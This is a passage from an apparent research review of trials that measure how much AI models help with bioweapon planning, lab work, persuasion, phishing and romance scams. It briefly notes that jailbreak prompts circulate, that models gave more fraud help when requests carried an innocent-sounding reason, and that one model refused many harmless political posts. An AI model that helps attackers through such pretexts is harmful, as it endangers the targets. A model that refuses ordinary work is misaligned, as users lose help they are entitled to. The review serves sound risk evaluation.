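The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed in their interviews ranged in size from under 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. A study that splits 110 people evenly between two groups has about an 86% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 25%. Three of the 16 were unlikely ever to be published, for proprietary or security reasons, so published results may not represent what researchers have found.

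Experts disagree about the significance threshold. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets it at 0.005 for new causal claims, to guard against results that won't replicate. Vaccaro and colleagues keep it at 0.05 and advise against strict corrections for testing many outcomes, because such corrections can hide real risks. A trial with enough participants can satisfy both, but with only 110, the stricter threshold cuts the chance of detecting that rise from 86% to 60%. A developer deciding whether to add safeguards should probably use 0.05 and accept the extra false alarms, while a researcher claiming to have proved that a model helps terrorists should meet the 0.005 threshold.

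If a developer wants to use a non-significant result as evidence of safety, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend an *equivalence test*, in which researchers decide beforehand how much uplift would be too small to matter and then check whether the data rule out anything larger. A null result from one of the small trials above could pass such a test only if that limit were set high. *STREAM (ChemBio)* more modestly recommends that developers state which effects their trial had the power to detect.

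Trials with too few people to estimate U can still show some of what limits novices. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study too small for significant results, argues for watching how people work with a model as well as testing hypotheses. A researcher might, for example, see five novices misread the same instruction.

### Amazon's trial across four kinds of weapon

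Amazon ran a much larger planning trial on a model before release, in which 527 non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*). Participants had taken at least one relevant college course but hadn't finished a degree in the subject, except in the nuclear part, which had no minimum requirement.

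Each domain had three groups of roughly 45 people. The first group planned for a day with only the internet, then revised its plans on a second day with the model. The second planned with only the internet and stopped after the first day. The third had the model from the start. Comparing first-day plans made with and without the model gives what Gupta and colleagues call *generative* uplift, the model's help in creating a plan. Comparing the first group's plans before and after revision gives *revisionist* uplift, the model's help in improving a plan. Four to six experts graded each plan without knowing whether its author had used the model.

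The researchers counted uplift as material only if some measure of plan quality improved by at least 10% of its scale, and the improvement was statistically significant, in both comparisons. Only the radiological plans passed:

| Domain | Share with instructions rated expert-level | Experts' estimated chance of delivery | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | 11% | No |
| Biological | 19% | 7% | No |
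| Radiological | 68% | 23% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | 8% | No |

The first two columns of figures describe only plans written with the model. Experts rated the quality of its instructions almost identically in the chemical and radiological domains, so a developer who relied on those ratings would have considered the two equally worrying. However, only one showed material uplift over a web search. Four domains and one model aren't enough to establish how often expert ratings mislead, but this is direct evidence that a model can give expert-level instructions without measurably improving novices' plans.

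A finding of "no material uplift" doesn't rule out some uplift. The trial used a Bonferroni correction, one of the strict corrections that Vaccaro and colleagues warn about, and a plan could improve in one comparison but not the other. For instance, chemical plans improved on some operational measures when people revised them with the model. In at least one domain, the two comparisons gave significant results in opposite directions.

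The revision comparison is also flawed because nobody revised a plan without the model, so any improvement on the second day could have come from the extra day of work. Giving some of the controls a second day with only the internet would have separated the model's effect from that of the extra time. The generative comparison doesn't have this problem, and it showed significant gains in the technical quality of the radiological plans.

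Amazon responded by retraining the model and updating its content filters, and reports that the new version no longer exceeded the thresholds. That is a sensible use of a trial, but it means nobody can check the original result against what people do with the released model. The experts' estimates are also untested. The experts judged an attack's chance of success from a document, and couldn't see whether the person who wrote it, who had taken one college course in the subject, could have followed it.

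## Trials of novices in a real laboratory

In a *wet-lab* trial, participants handle real cells and chemicals instead of writing plans, and researchers measure what they produce. Hong and colleagues published the largest public trial of this kind in February 2026. They ran it for Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do in synthetic biology.

### How the trial worked

Active Site recruited 153 people, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. About four in five were undergraduates, and half came from a biological field. Everyone took a four-hour course in using language models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to a group that could use models and 76 to a group that could use only the internet. From late June to late August 2025, the laboratory held 39 four-hour sessions for each participant.

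The participants worked alone on five harmless proxy tasks: micropipetting (measuring tiny volumes of liquid), cell culture, molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA), virus production and RNA quantification. Together, these tasks resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, but the virus in the trial can't reproduce by itself. Active Site provided the equipment and materials, set a goal for each task and taught only safety, so participants had to find their own methods. The main outcome was the share of people who completed a core sequence of cell culture, cloning and virus production.

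Firewalls blocked the internet group's access to chatbots and to the AI-written summaries in search engines. Four of its members admitted occasionally using AI for help with the study, but excluding them didn't change any conclusion. The model group had the same internet access plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off. The trial therefore gives evidence about p1 and p0 (the chances of success with and without a model) but almost none about c, the share of harmful attempts that a model would assist.

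Participants knew which group they were in, but the staff who assessed their work didn't. Two coordinators collected the samples under code names and mixed the two groups' samples before the assessment.

### Results

Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence (5.2%), and so did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of these rates, which is the uplift ratio U, is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The results for the separate tasks look slightly better for the models:

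| Task | Succeeded, internet only | Succeeded, with models |
|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% |
| RNA quantification | 7% | 10% |

The largest difference was in cell culture, where 68.8% of the model group succeeded, against 55.3% of the other group (P = 0.059). That P value comes from a one-sided test for a benefit, and a two-sided test would give a value roughly twice as large. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was wider (79.7% against 62.5%, P = 0.025). However, leaving out people who quit can bias the comparison, because the two groups may have quit for different reasons. The model group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner.

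Hong and colleagues also combined the five tasks in one statistical analysis that adjusted for differences in participants' skill. They estimated that participants were 1.42 times as likely to succeed on a typical task with models as without them, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) from 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less trust than the main comparison, which they had registered in advance.

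The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people got past each one. The model group was ahead at 21 of them. Anyone who reaches a late step has passed the earlier ones, so a group that gets more people started will tend to stay ahead. The 22 steps are therefore closer to four pieces of evidence than to 22. Chance would almost never produce such a one-sided result across 22 independent steps, but it could do so more easily here. In an analysis of each task as a whole, the probability that models helped people get further ranged from 81% to 96%.

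### Why nine completions settle so little

The trial had only nine completions, so one or two people could have reversed the result. If one more person had succeeded with models and one fewer without, U would have been 1.23 instead of 0.79. The difference between the two success rates is −1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −10 to +7. Models would roughly double the internet group's success rate at the top of that range and substantially reduce it at the bottom. The trial doesn't establish whether models helped, hurt or made no difference.

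Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Given the internet group's actual rate of 6.6%, they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (a rise to about 12%) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling (to about 17%). A trial would need more than 500 people in each group to detect a doubling of the success rate with the 95% power that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend.

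The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not give novices a dramatic gain on these tasks over two months, but it is poor evidence against a moderate gain. The U of 5 in Vaccaro and colleagues' example is well above the top of the trial's interval, but a U of 2 is not.

Many specialists had expected a larger gain. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people before the results came out. The median forecast was that 12% would complete the core sequence without models and 27% with them. Superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) came closest, at 8% and 16%, and virologists were least accurate, at 30% and 40%. But the virologists' forecasts imply a U of only 1.3, against 2 for the superforecasters, so they mainly overestimated what novices could do, with or without a model. Only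 17 virologists took part, so their ranking could easily be due to chance.

The trial's conditions make it hard to apply even the success rates to a real offender. Active Site made success easier by supplying a working laboratory, simplifying the cloning and letting people practise each task separately. But an offender could take longer than eight weeks, study in the evenings and ask other people for help. These differences would affect both p1 and p0, so it isn't obvious whether the gap between them would grow or shrink.

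### Hands-on skill

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Luca Righetti, a co-author of the laboratory trial, cites this result in a post for METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities. In the trial a few months later, novices with o3 and rival models completed the core sequence no more often than novices with a search engine. The computer-based trial by Zhang and colleagues had found large gains on written biology questions, so at least some of that benefit must not carry over to laboratory work.

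A common explanation is *tacit knowledge*, know-how that people gain through practice and find hard to put into words. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, argues that laboratory skills come from hands-on mentorship, which reading can't replace. The participants' opinions partly support her. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because a video can show a movement that text can only describe. Between the second and eighth weeks, people who had models became less convinced that the models helped them, while people without models became more convinced that models would have helped.

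A lack of physical skill explains the results by task less well. Hong and colleagues expected cell culture to be difficult because it requires sterile technique and judging cells by eye. Yet more than half the internet group succeeded at it, and models seemed to help most with this task. Models didn't raise the success rate in cloning, although much of that task is planning that people can do at a computer. If physical skill were the whole problem, models should have helped more with cloning than with cell culture.

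Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that "tacit knowledge" covers skills that vary widely in difficulty. They estimate that a person can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but that diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. In their view, the simplest routes to biological misuse require only the basic skills. As evidence that ordinary people can learn these skills, they cite the 7,500 students, some still at school, who enter a competition to engineer biological systems each year. These students usually have teachers and a team, which the trial's participants didn't, so the competition is weaker evidence that people can learn the skills alone.

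Even if each skill is learnable, a project may need many of them. Olvera's *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* gives the example of a project with seven steps, each with a 50% chance of working. The whole project would succeed less than 1% of the time, and Olvera concludes that help with a few steps would leave the odds extremely low. Olvera is right about the absolute odds, but if a model raised the chance of success on three steps from 50% to 80%, the chance of completing all seven would rise from 0.8% to 3.2%. That fourfold increase could matter a great deal if one success would kill thousands of people.

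The multiplication also assumes that success at one step is unrelated to success at the next, which doesn't match the trial. In the internet group, 18% succeeded at cloning and 12% at virus production. If these successes were unrelated, about 2% of the group should have managed both, but at least 6.6% did. People who succeeded at one difficult task were evidently more likely to succeed at another. Multiplying average success rates therefore underestimates the most able novices, who matter most for misuse. The calculation also assumes one try per step, so it underestimates what a persistent person can do with unlimited attempts, which the trial allowed.

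### Poor questions

Another explanation is that the models could have helped but the novices didn't know how to ask. In his post for METR, Righetti points out that such a trial measures a model's capability combined with people's ability to use it, and that many participants may have been slow to learn. For example, 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model find the problem. Hong and colleagues add that benchmark questions come from experts, who know the technical terms. A novice may leave out a crucial detail, fail to notice that an answer is wrong, or not know what to ask next.

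If this were the main problem, we might expect people who used the models more to do better. Hong and colleagues could check this only in cell culture, the one task with enough successes. Neither the amount of text people exchanged with models nor the number of images they uploaded clearly predicted success. This is weak evidence against the explanation, because the estimate for text was compatible with a substantial benefit, and people who are stuck tend to ask more questions, which could hide the benefit of asking. A future trial could test the explanation properly by first giving a random half of the model group several weeks of practice with the models.

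In the internet group, participants who scored higher on a test of nonverbal reasoning were more likely to succeed at cell culture. The estimated association was similar in the model group but not statistically significant, so there was no sign that a chatbot made up for a lack of aptitude.

### Wrong advice

In Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, Joe Torres, another of the trial's authors, blamed the models, which he said would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". The trial data weakly support this explanation. People with models submitted their first requests for cloning materials sooner than the internet group, but were about equally likely to request the right ones.

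*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes a closer analysis of the same records by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. The team reconstructed what each participant did and when, read the participants' conversations with the models, and checked their laboratory notebooks. They concentrated on the part of the cloning task that requires only a computer. Each participant had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied collection and choose a suitable method of joining them. Given enough context, a language model should be able to advise on both.

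According to the original coding, 56 people in the model group had requested the right pieces and only four had requested the wrong ones. Since just 12 people went on to succeed, most of the failures seemed to have happened at the bench. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, of which only some were right. The notebooks revealed that a large number then used the wrong ones. The team therefore recoded each person by what they had used in their last attempt:

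| Model group, molecular cloning | People |
|---|---|
| Assigned to the group | 77 |
| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Used the right DNA in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Under the original coding, about 21% of the people with the right materials succeeded (12 of 56). After the recoding, 41% of the people with a workable plan did (12 of 29). Rodriguez and colleagues treat 41% as an upper bound on the success rate at the bench, because people with a wrong plan might have failed there anyway. They conclude that wrong advice explains part of the low uplift, so the trial doesn't prove that hands-on skill is the barrier.

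This correction is valid, but much of the hands-on explanation still holds. Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 had a wrong plan in their last attempt and 17 had a workable one. More than half the people with a workable plan still didn't produce the right result. Classifying people by their last attempt could also confuse the two explanations, because someone who chose the right pieces, failed because of poor technique and then switched to the wrong pieces would count as a planning failure.

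These counts also cover only the people with models. The internet group had to make the same choices and succeeded slightly more often. The models' wrong advice may have made people worse at planning, or the models may have been no better than a search engine at a task where they should have had an advantage. Comparing the two groups' notebooks by the same rules would help to show which.

The effects of bad advice and bad questions are also hard to separate, because a model's advice depends on what the user tells it. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2025 models handled low-quality prompts much worse than 2026 models do. A novice who forgets to mention an important detail may therefore get a useful answer from a newer model where an older one would have guessed. If so, better models could reduce both problems even if users don't improve.

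### What newer models might change

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the serious mistakes found in the transcripts, and suggest that future trials could therefore find more uplift. This is a reasonable prediction, but no such gain has yet been measured in the laboratory. In early 2025, o3's scores on virology questions also gave reason to expect uplift, but the trial didn't find the expected gain.

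The recoded figures allow a rough estimate of how much difference better advice might make. If a newer model had given a workable plan to all 31 people who had a wrong one, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 of the 77 people in the model group would have completed the cloning task. That is 32%, compared with 18% of the internet group, for a U of about 1.8. The true figure could well be lower, because the people who found a workable plan with the older models may also have been better at lab work. Cloning is also only one part of the core sequence, and most people failed at virus production too.

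Newer models still make many mistakes on harder cloning problems. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tests whether models can design complete cloning experiments. GPT-6 Astra, the best model tested, scored 30.6% overall and passed 27.0% of the tasks that required a full protocol. It often failed because it left out something an experienced scientist would include, such as a control, and seldom because it lacked basic facts. *BenchBench-Cloning* concludes that current systems are convincing enough to mislead the people most likely to rely on them.

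This result is consistent with the reanalysis, because a model can avoid the particular errors of 2025 and still fail at a more demanding task. It suggests that the user's ability to judge an answer will still matter. Given ten attempts at each of the 50 protocol tasks, Astra solved 36 at least once. An expert might recognise a good attempt among the ten, but a novice might have to try them to find it.

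Other new tests cover the help a novice needs after something goes wrong. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces 100 tasks in which models interpret raw experimental data. A good score would be some evidence that a model can explain a failed experiment from a photograph, but not that a novice would take the photograph or could carry out the fix.

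Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial with 2026 models. After forecasters learned the 2025 results, Parry and colleagues surveyed them again. The median prediction was that 7% of the model group would complete the core sequence if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. These forecasts came from mostly the same group that had been too optimistic about the first trial, and the forecasters may have overcorrected.

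Time is a bigger obstacle than money to repeating the trial. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, which Righetti compares with an estimated $0.4 million and $2.9 million for two leading biology benchmarks. But it occupied a team of four for more than a year, and developers released four new frontier models while it ran. A developer usually has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Righetti therefore proposes running laboratory trials about twice a year, separately from any release, and using the results to check whether the faster benchmarks predict anything.

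The benchmarks now lack a regular comparison with what people can do, and this would provide one. But testing one model every six months would produce only a handful of comparisons in several years, so each trial should include several models of different strength. Righetti also accepts that the plan works only if a developer can strengthen a model's safeguards after release. A developer can't do that for a model that people have already downloaded. If a model's help could lead to a catastrophe within months, a trial after release would come too late.

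### Whether novices are the wrong people to test

Some critics think a larger trial of novices would still test the wrong people. In their view, trained people gain more from a model because they can ask precise questions and reject bad answers. They also start closer to success, so help with one missing step may be enough. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attempted biological attacks in the 1990s, had members with graduate degrees, and a senior American biodefence scientist probably sent the anthrax letters of 2001. If experts benefit first, a developer that waits for a trial to show uplift among novices could miss the danger for years.

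The usual reply is that there are far more novices than experts. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, people who want to carry out biological attacks rarely have the expertise and resources to succeed. A model could remove that protection. The article quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who worries that average people might gain the ability to kill on a large scale and that experts might cause even more destruction than they could before.

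The formula for extra harm makes the disagreement easier to see. Suppose a model raises the chance of success by 1 percentage point for 500 novices and by 20 points for 10 trained biologists. It adds five successes among the novices and two among the biologists. If an attack by a trained biologist typically does three times as much harm, the biologists account for more of the extra harm. Nobody knows the real numbers, so neither side can settle the disagreement by citing the number of novices or the skill of experts.

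Experts might also gain less than the critics expect, since they already know much of what a model could tell them. There is little direct evidence on this. In OpenAI's trial of GPT-4, which tested research for a biological threat through written tasks, experts' accuracy rose by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. In Active Site's trial, prior biology experience made no clear difference to how much models helped with cell culture. But all the participants were near-beginners, so this result doesn't show whether models help trained scientists less than novices.

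A laboratory trial of experts would be harder to run. Righetti notes that expert teams are difficult to recruit, that success at original research is harder to define than success at an established procedure, and that the work needs closer oversight. Experts also differ from one another far more than beginners do, so a small trial could put the better scientists in one group by chance. One solution is to have each scientist do two tasks of similar difficulty, one with a model and one without, in random order. Each scientist then serves as their own control, so the trial needs fewer of them. The method depends on the two tasks being equally hard, and on the scientists not learning from the first task how to do the second.

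## Trials of persuasion and fraud that measure what targets do

A trial of persuasion or fraud can come much closer to a real attack than a laboratory trial, which has to stop well short of one. Researchers can recruit people as targets and count how many do what a real persuader or fraudster would want, such as change their mind, click a link or send money. To prevent harm, they can put a harmless page behind the link or limit the payment to a pound.

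In these trials, p1 is the chance that one message or conversation works on its target when a model is used, and p0 is the chance without a model. The model usually writes everything itself, so the trials compare a model alone with people alone. That comparison reflects real misuse reasonably well if an offender can hand the whole job to the model.

### Persuasion and donations

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, with 6,923 targets and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, targets rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and then rated the position again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was human. A control group chatted with a model about something non-political.

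The researchers instructed the models to persuade by supplying information. That strategy had worked best in Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues' experiments with 76,977 people, reported in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*.

The human persuaders also had help. The best could win up to £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the policy positions and did about eight hours of paid research. The table shows how many points agreement shifted compared with the control group.

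| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they produced | Models' advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The models shifted opinions by about 13 points, 2.7 times as much as the ordinary workers did but only 1.6 times as much as the debaters. A model would therefore add more to an amateur operation than to one that already employs skilled persuaders.

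The models' advantage seems to come from how much they can write. They replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the models to the debaters' speed and length, the models did no better than debaters who had returned for eight hours of coaching (a difference of 0.0 points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to +1.6). The experiment changed speed and length together, so it can't separate their effects.

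Unrestricted models made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and restricted ones made about 12. Across groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Targets were also very poor at noticing false claims. An offender who doesn't care about accuracy may therefore lose little persuasiveness by having the model make things up.

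The fourth experiment measured donations. Each target talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6p and the model increased it by 21.3p. The gap between them was 14.7p, with a 95% interval from 11.3p to 18.1p.

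The abstract's figure for the model, "more than 3x more effective", is the ratio of the two gains over the control group, not of the total donations. This ratio is imprecise, and less reliable than the gap in pence between the two gains, because the interval for the canvassers' gain runs from 1.5p to 11.6p.

All the conversations took place in text between strangers. The human persuaders couldn't paste in prepared answers, which may have slowed them down. The stakes were also low, and someone who gives part of an unexpected bonus to a famous charity may be much more careful with their savings.

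### Phishing emails

A phishing trial can send almost the same email a criminal would and change only what happens after the click. In *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) tested personalised emails on 101 people. In the control group, 12% clicked. The rate was 54% for emails by human experts and for emails by an automated AI system, and 56% when a person could intervene in the system's work.

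According to an earlier version of the paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), the automated emails came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and each group contained a quarter of the participants. With about 25 people per group, the 95% interval for the difference between the experts and the model runs from about −27 to +27 percentage points, so the trial is weak evidence that the model matched the experts. It is good evidence that the personalised emails worked better than the control email.

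A much larger trial found that a human expert did better than language models. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) tested 7,741 employees of a German university during its regular phishing training. The study's system searched the web for each person's email address, then used freely downloadable models to write a profile of the person and a matching email. For comparison, a researcher with expertise in phishing wrote personalised emails to 100 people.

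| Type of email | Delivered | Clicks | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised, by a researcher | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Personalised, by models | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Generic, by people | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, by a model | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |

(The paper gives 10.0% for the models' personalised emails because it divides by the number sent.)

Personalisation probably raised the click rate by a factor of 1.5 to 2 in the trial by Czybik and colleagues, who conclude that it almost tripled the rate. Only people with information online received personalised emails, while most people who received generic emails had none. The lower estimate is based on 600 recipients of generic emails who did have information online. Their click rates averaged about 7% for the model's version and 5% for the human version.

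Per email, the models were less than half as successful as the researcher, an uplift ratio of 0.43. Under the formula for extra harm, switching from the researcher to the models would reduce harm if N, the number of attempts, stayed the same. But the researcher spent about seven minutes on each email, 11 hours and 40 minutes in all, and got 24 clicks. The automated system got 330 clicks at about three cents per email. A criminal with little time could do more damage with the less effective emails by sending many more of them.

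The two trials had different findings about human experts, possibly because the larger one used weaker models or because its targets had received a warning and training material a week before the first email. The trials differ in too many ways to identify the cause.

More personal information doesn't always make an email more effective. In the university trial, the third of staff with the longest profiles clicked on about 6% of the models' personalised emails, compared with about 12% for everyone else. These people may have been more careful, or the models may have used the extra material badly. *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for the second explanation. In its study of 180 American workers, wrong or vague details in simulated emails made people suspicious. Still, the share who said they would click rose from 31.9% when the model knew only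 their workplace to 43.0% when it also knew about their job, a coworker and a shared project. The workers knew the emails were fake, and Francia and colleagues say the results can't be used to estimate real click rates.

Some trials have no human-written emails for comparison. For *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025), 108 older volunteers in California received 268 AI-written emails, and 12 people (11%) clicked on a link. This result estimates p1 but not p0, so it doesn't show that the models made phishing more effective.

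### A week-long imitation of a romance scam

In a romance-baiting scam, the scammer builds a relationship by text over weeks or months, then steers the victim towards a fake investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) imitated the trust-building stage with 22 volunteers. Each volunteer exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners for seven days, without knowing that one was an AI system built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The system added typing delays and small mistakes to seem human. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

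The model persuaded ten of the volunteers (46%) to install its app, and the human partners persuaded four (18%) to install theirs. A gap this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time if all four who installed the human partner's app also installed the model's, and about 18% of the time if none of them did. The two apps, a puzzle game and a productivity tool, also may not have been equally appealing.

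The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, so the trial doesn't show that a model would outperform an experienced scammer. Volunteers trusted the model more on the combined trust score (P = 0.007), and several described it as a good listener. But the researchers had asked volunteers to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner, whereas a real target can stop replying.

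### Agreeing to write propaganda

Other tests measure only whether a model will write the harmful message. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) collects claims from media outlets and official accounts linked to the Russian, Chinese and Iranian states. Each week, it selects 50 claims that would be harmful if widely believed, leaving out any that an automated fact-check rates as true. It asks 17 models to help promote each claim on social media, using four prompts that don't mention disinformation or the claim's origin. An LLM judge counts an answer as compliance if it repeats the claim at full strength or makes it worse.

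In July 2026, compliance ranged from 9.0% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to 90.7% for Ministral 14B, a small model from the French company Mistral. The researchers also gave the models 50 harmless political facts, such as that France hosted the 2024 Olympics. Haiku complied with only 70% of these requests, so its low score partly reflects general caution about political posts. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a post every time but weakened the claim in 35.4% of its answers, which left its compliance at 44.5%.

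Quelle and colleagues say their benchmark measures a model's propensity for use in a state campaign, not its effect on anyone's beliefs. The two can differ greatly. Anthropic's three models had the lowest compliance scores in the benchmark, but an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, was consistently the most persuasive in the trial by Hackenburg and colleagues.

These results are compatible because the requests in the persuasion trial were for ordinary things, such as arguing for a policy or raising money for a charity. A developer couldn't refuse them without also refusing campaigners and fundraisers. Many fraudulent messages look just as ordinary. Czybik and colleagues' models mostly wrote about academic matters such as conferences and collaborations, and three popular safety filters flagged none of the romance-baiting conversations that Gressel and colleagues tested. In the AI Security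 Institute's fraud tests, too, models gave more help when a request came with an innocent-sounding reason.

A high compliance score can also overstate a model's influence. Ministral 14B promoted almost every claim, but a reader may spend only a few seconds on a social media post. The models in the persuasion trial had much longer with each person and made dozens of claims. If the volume of information persuaded people, a single post would probably have a much smaller effect.

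### From a response to a loss

These trials avoid one of an offender's hardest problems, reaching the target. Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to join the conversations. Czybik and colleagues had their server added to the university's list of approved senders, so the spam filter couldn't stop their emails. A filter that blocked 90% of both the personalised and the generic emails would cut the number of clicks by 90% without changing the ratio between their click rates. If personalised emails were better at getting past the filter, the trial would have underestimated their advantage.

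Clicking on a phishing link doesn't always lead to a loss. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) analyses 192,840 simulated phishing emails that an organisation sent to its employees between 2016 and 2020, before today's chatbots. Employees clicked on 12.47% of the emails, but submitted a password in only 2.99% of the cases where that was possible. Banks can also stop a scam before any money is lost. One of the older volunteers who clicked, an 85-year-old retired physician, told Heiding and Lermen that he had nearly lost money in a real scam, but his bank had declined the transaction.

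Most of the change in people's opinions didn't last. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of their targets again, five to ten months after the conversations. Among them, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. When people from the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave. This fading would weaken a long propaganda campaign unless it kept repeating the conversations. It matters much less for fraud, because a victim only has to believe the scammer until the payment goes through.

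An offender also has to decide whether a model is worth its cost. At three cents per email, cost is unlikely to deter anyone from automated phishing. But in romance-baiting, criminal groups already force trafficked people to do most of the work. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people from inside these operations, and their sources said trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for access to a model. The groups also leave the final stage, taking the victim's money, to their most skilled staff. The app request tested whether people would do a small favour, so it doesn't show whether a model could handle that final stage.

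### Comparison with the laboratory evidence

Models did well in the persuasion and romance trials, but in Active Site's laboratory trial novices with models did no better than those without. One likely reason is that a persuasive message can take effect as soon as the target reads it, while someone still has to carry out a laboratory protocol. The trials also made different comparisons, since Active Site compared people with and without a model, while most persuasion and fraud trials compared a model with people. Some of the persuasion experiments also used newer models, and their thousands of conversations allow much more precise estimates than the laboratory trial's nine completions.

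Many other forms of misuse combine both kinds of work. In a ransomware attack, for example, criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. A model could write the threatening messages and perhaps the code, but the criminals would still have to get past the victim's defences and collect the money without being caught. Neither a 13-point change in opinion nor a null result in cell culture and cloning reliably predicts how much a model would help them.

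## Records of real use and reported cases

In a trial, researchers choose the task and recruit the participants, so trials can't measure N, the number of attempts at a harmful act, or show what offenders ask a model for when nobody instructs them. Evidence on both has to come from records of real use, such as conversation logs, developers' reports on banned accounts, and lists of crimes in which someone used a model.

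### Conversation logs

WildChat, one of the first large public logs, contains a million conversations with ChatGPT. According to *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), its makers collected the conversations between April 2023 and May 2024 from people who had agreed to share their data. In return, users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each record contains the whole exchange, the user's location and a scrambled version of their internet address.

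*WildChat* (2024), the dataset's own paper, counted unsafe conversations by running two automated toxicity classifiers over the users' prompts and the chatbot's answers. It found a higher proportion of toxic text than in the comparison datasets. It also found that many users had copied jailbreak prompts word for word from the internet.

Toxicity is a poor measure of misuse because toxicity classifiers detect things like insults, threats and sexual content. A classifier might flag an explicit story that harms nobody and miss a polite request for a phishing email.

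WildChat's users may not be typical either. *Trust No Bot* (2024), a study of what people disclose to chatbots, warns that the way WildChat collected its data may have encouraged people to use it for sensitive or forbidden tasks. But a careful criminal would probably avoid a service that shares its conversations with researchers. These effects would skew estimates of misuse in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger. ShareGPT, another collection, consists of conversations that users chose to share, and few people would share evidence of a crime.

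Developers have far larger logs. They can protect users' privacy by having a model label the conversations and publishing only the totals, though outsiders then can't check the labels. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) mentions one search of this kind, which covered 30 days of activity associated with what Anthropic calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could also have had harmful uses. Anthropic doesn't say how many users or conversations it searched, so the 35 can't be converted to a rate.

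### From flagged conversations to misuse

Even a classifier built to detect misuse can give a bad estimate of how common it is. Suppose 1 in every 1,000 conversations is an attempt at misuse, and the classifier flags 90% of those and 1% of the rest. It will flag about 1.1% of all conversations, but only about 8% of those will be real attempts. If misuse stopped, the flagged share would fall only to 1.0%.

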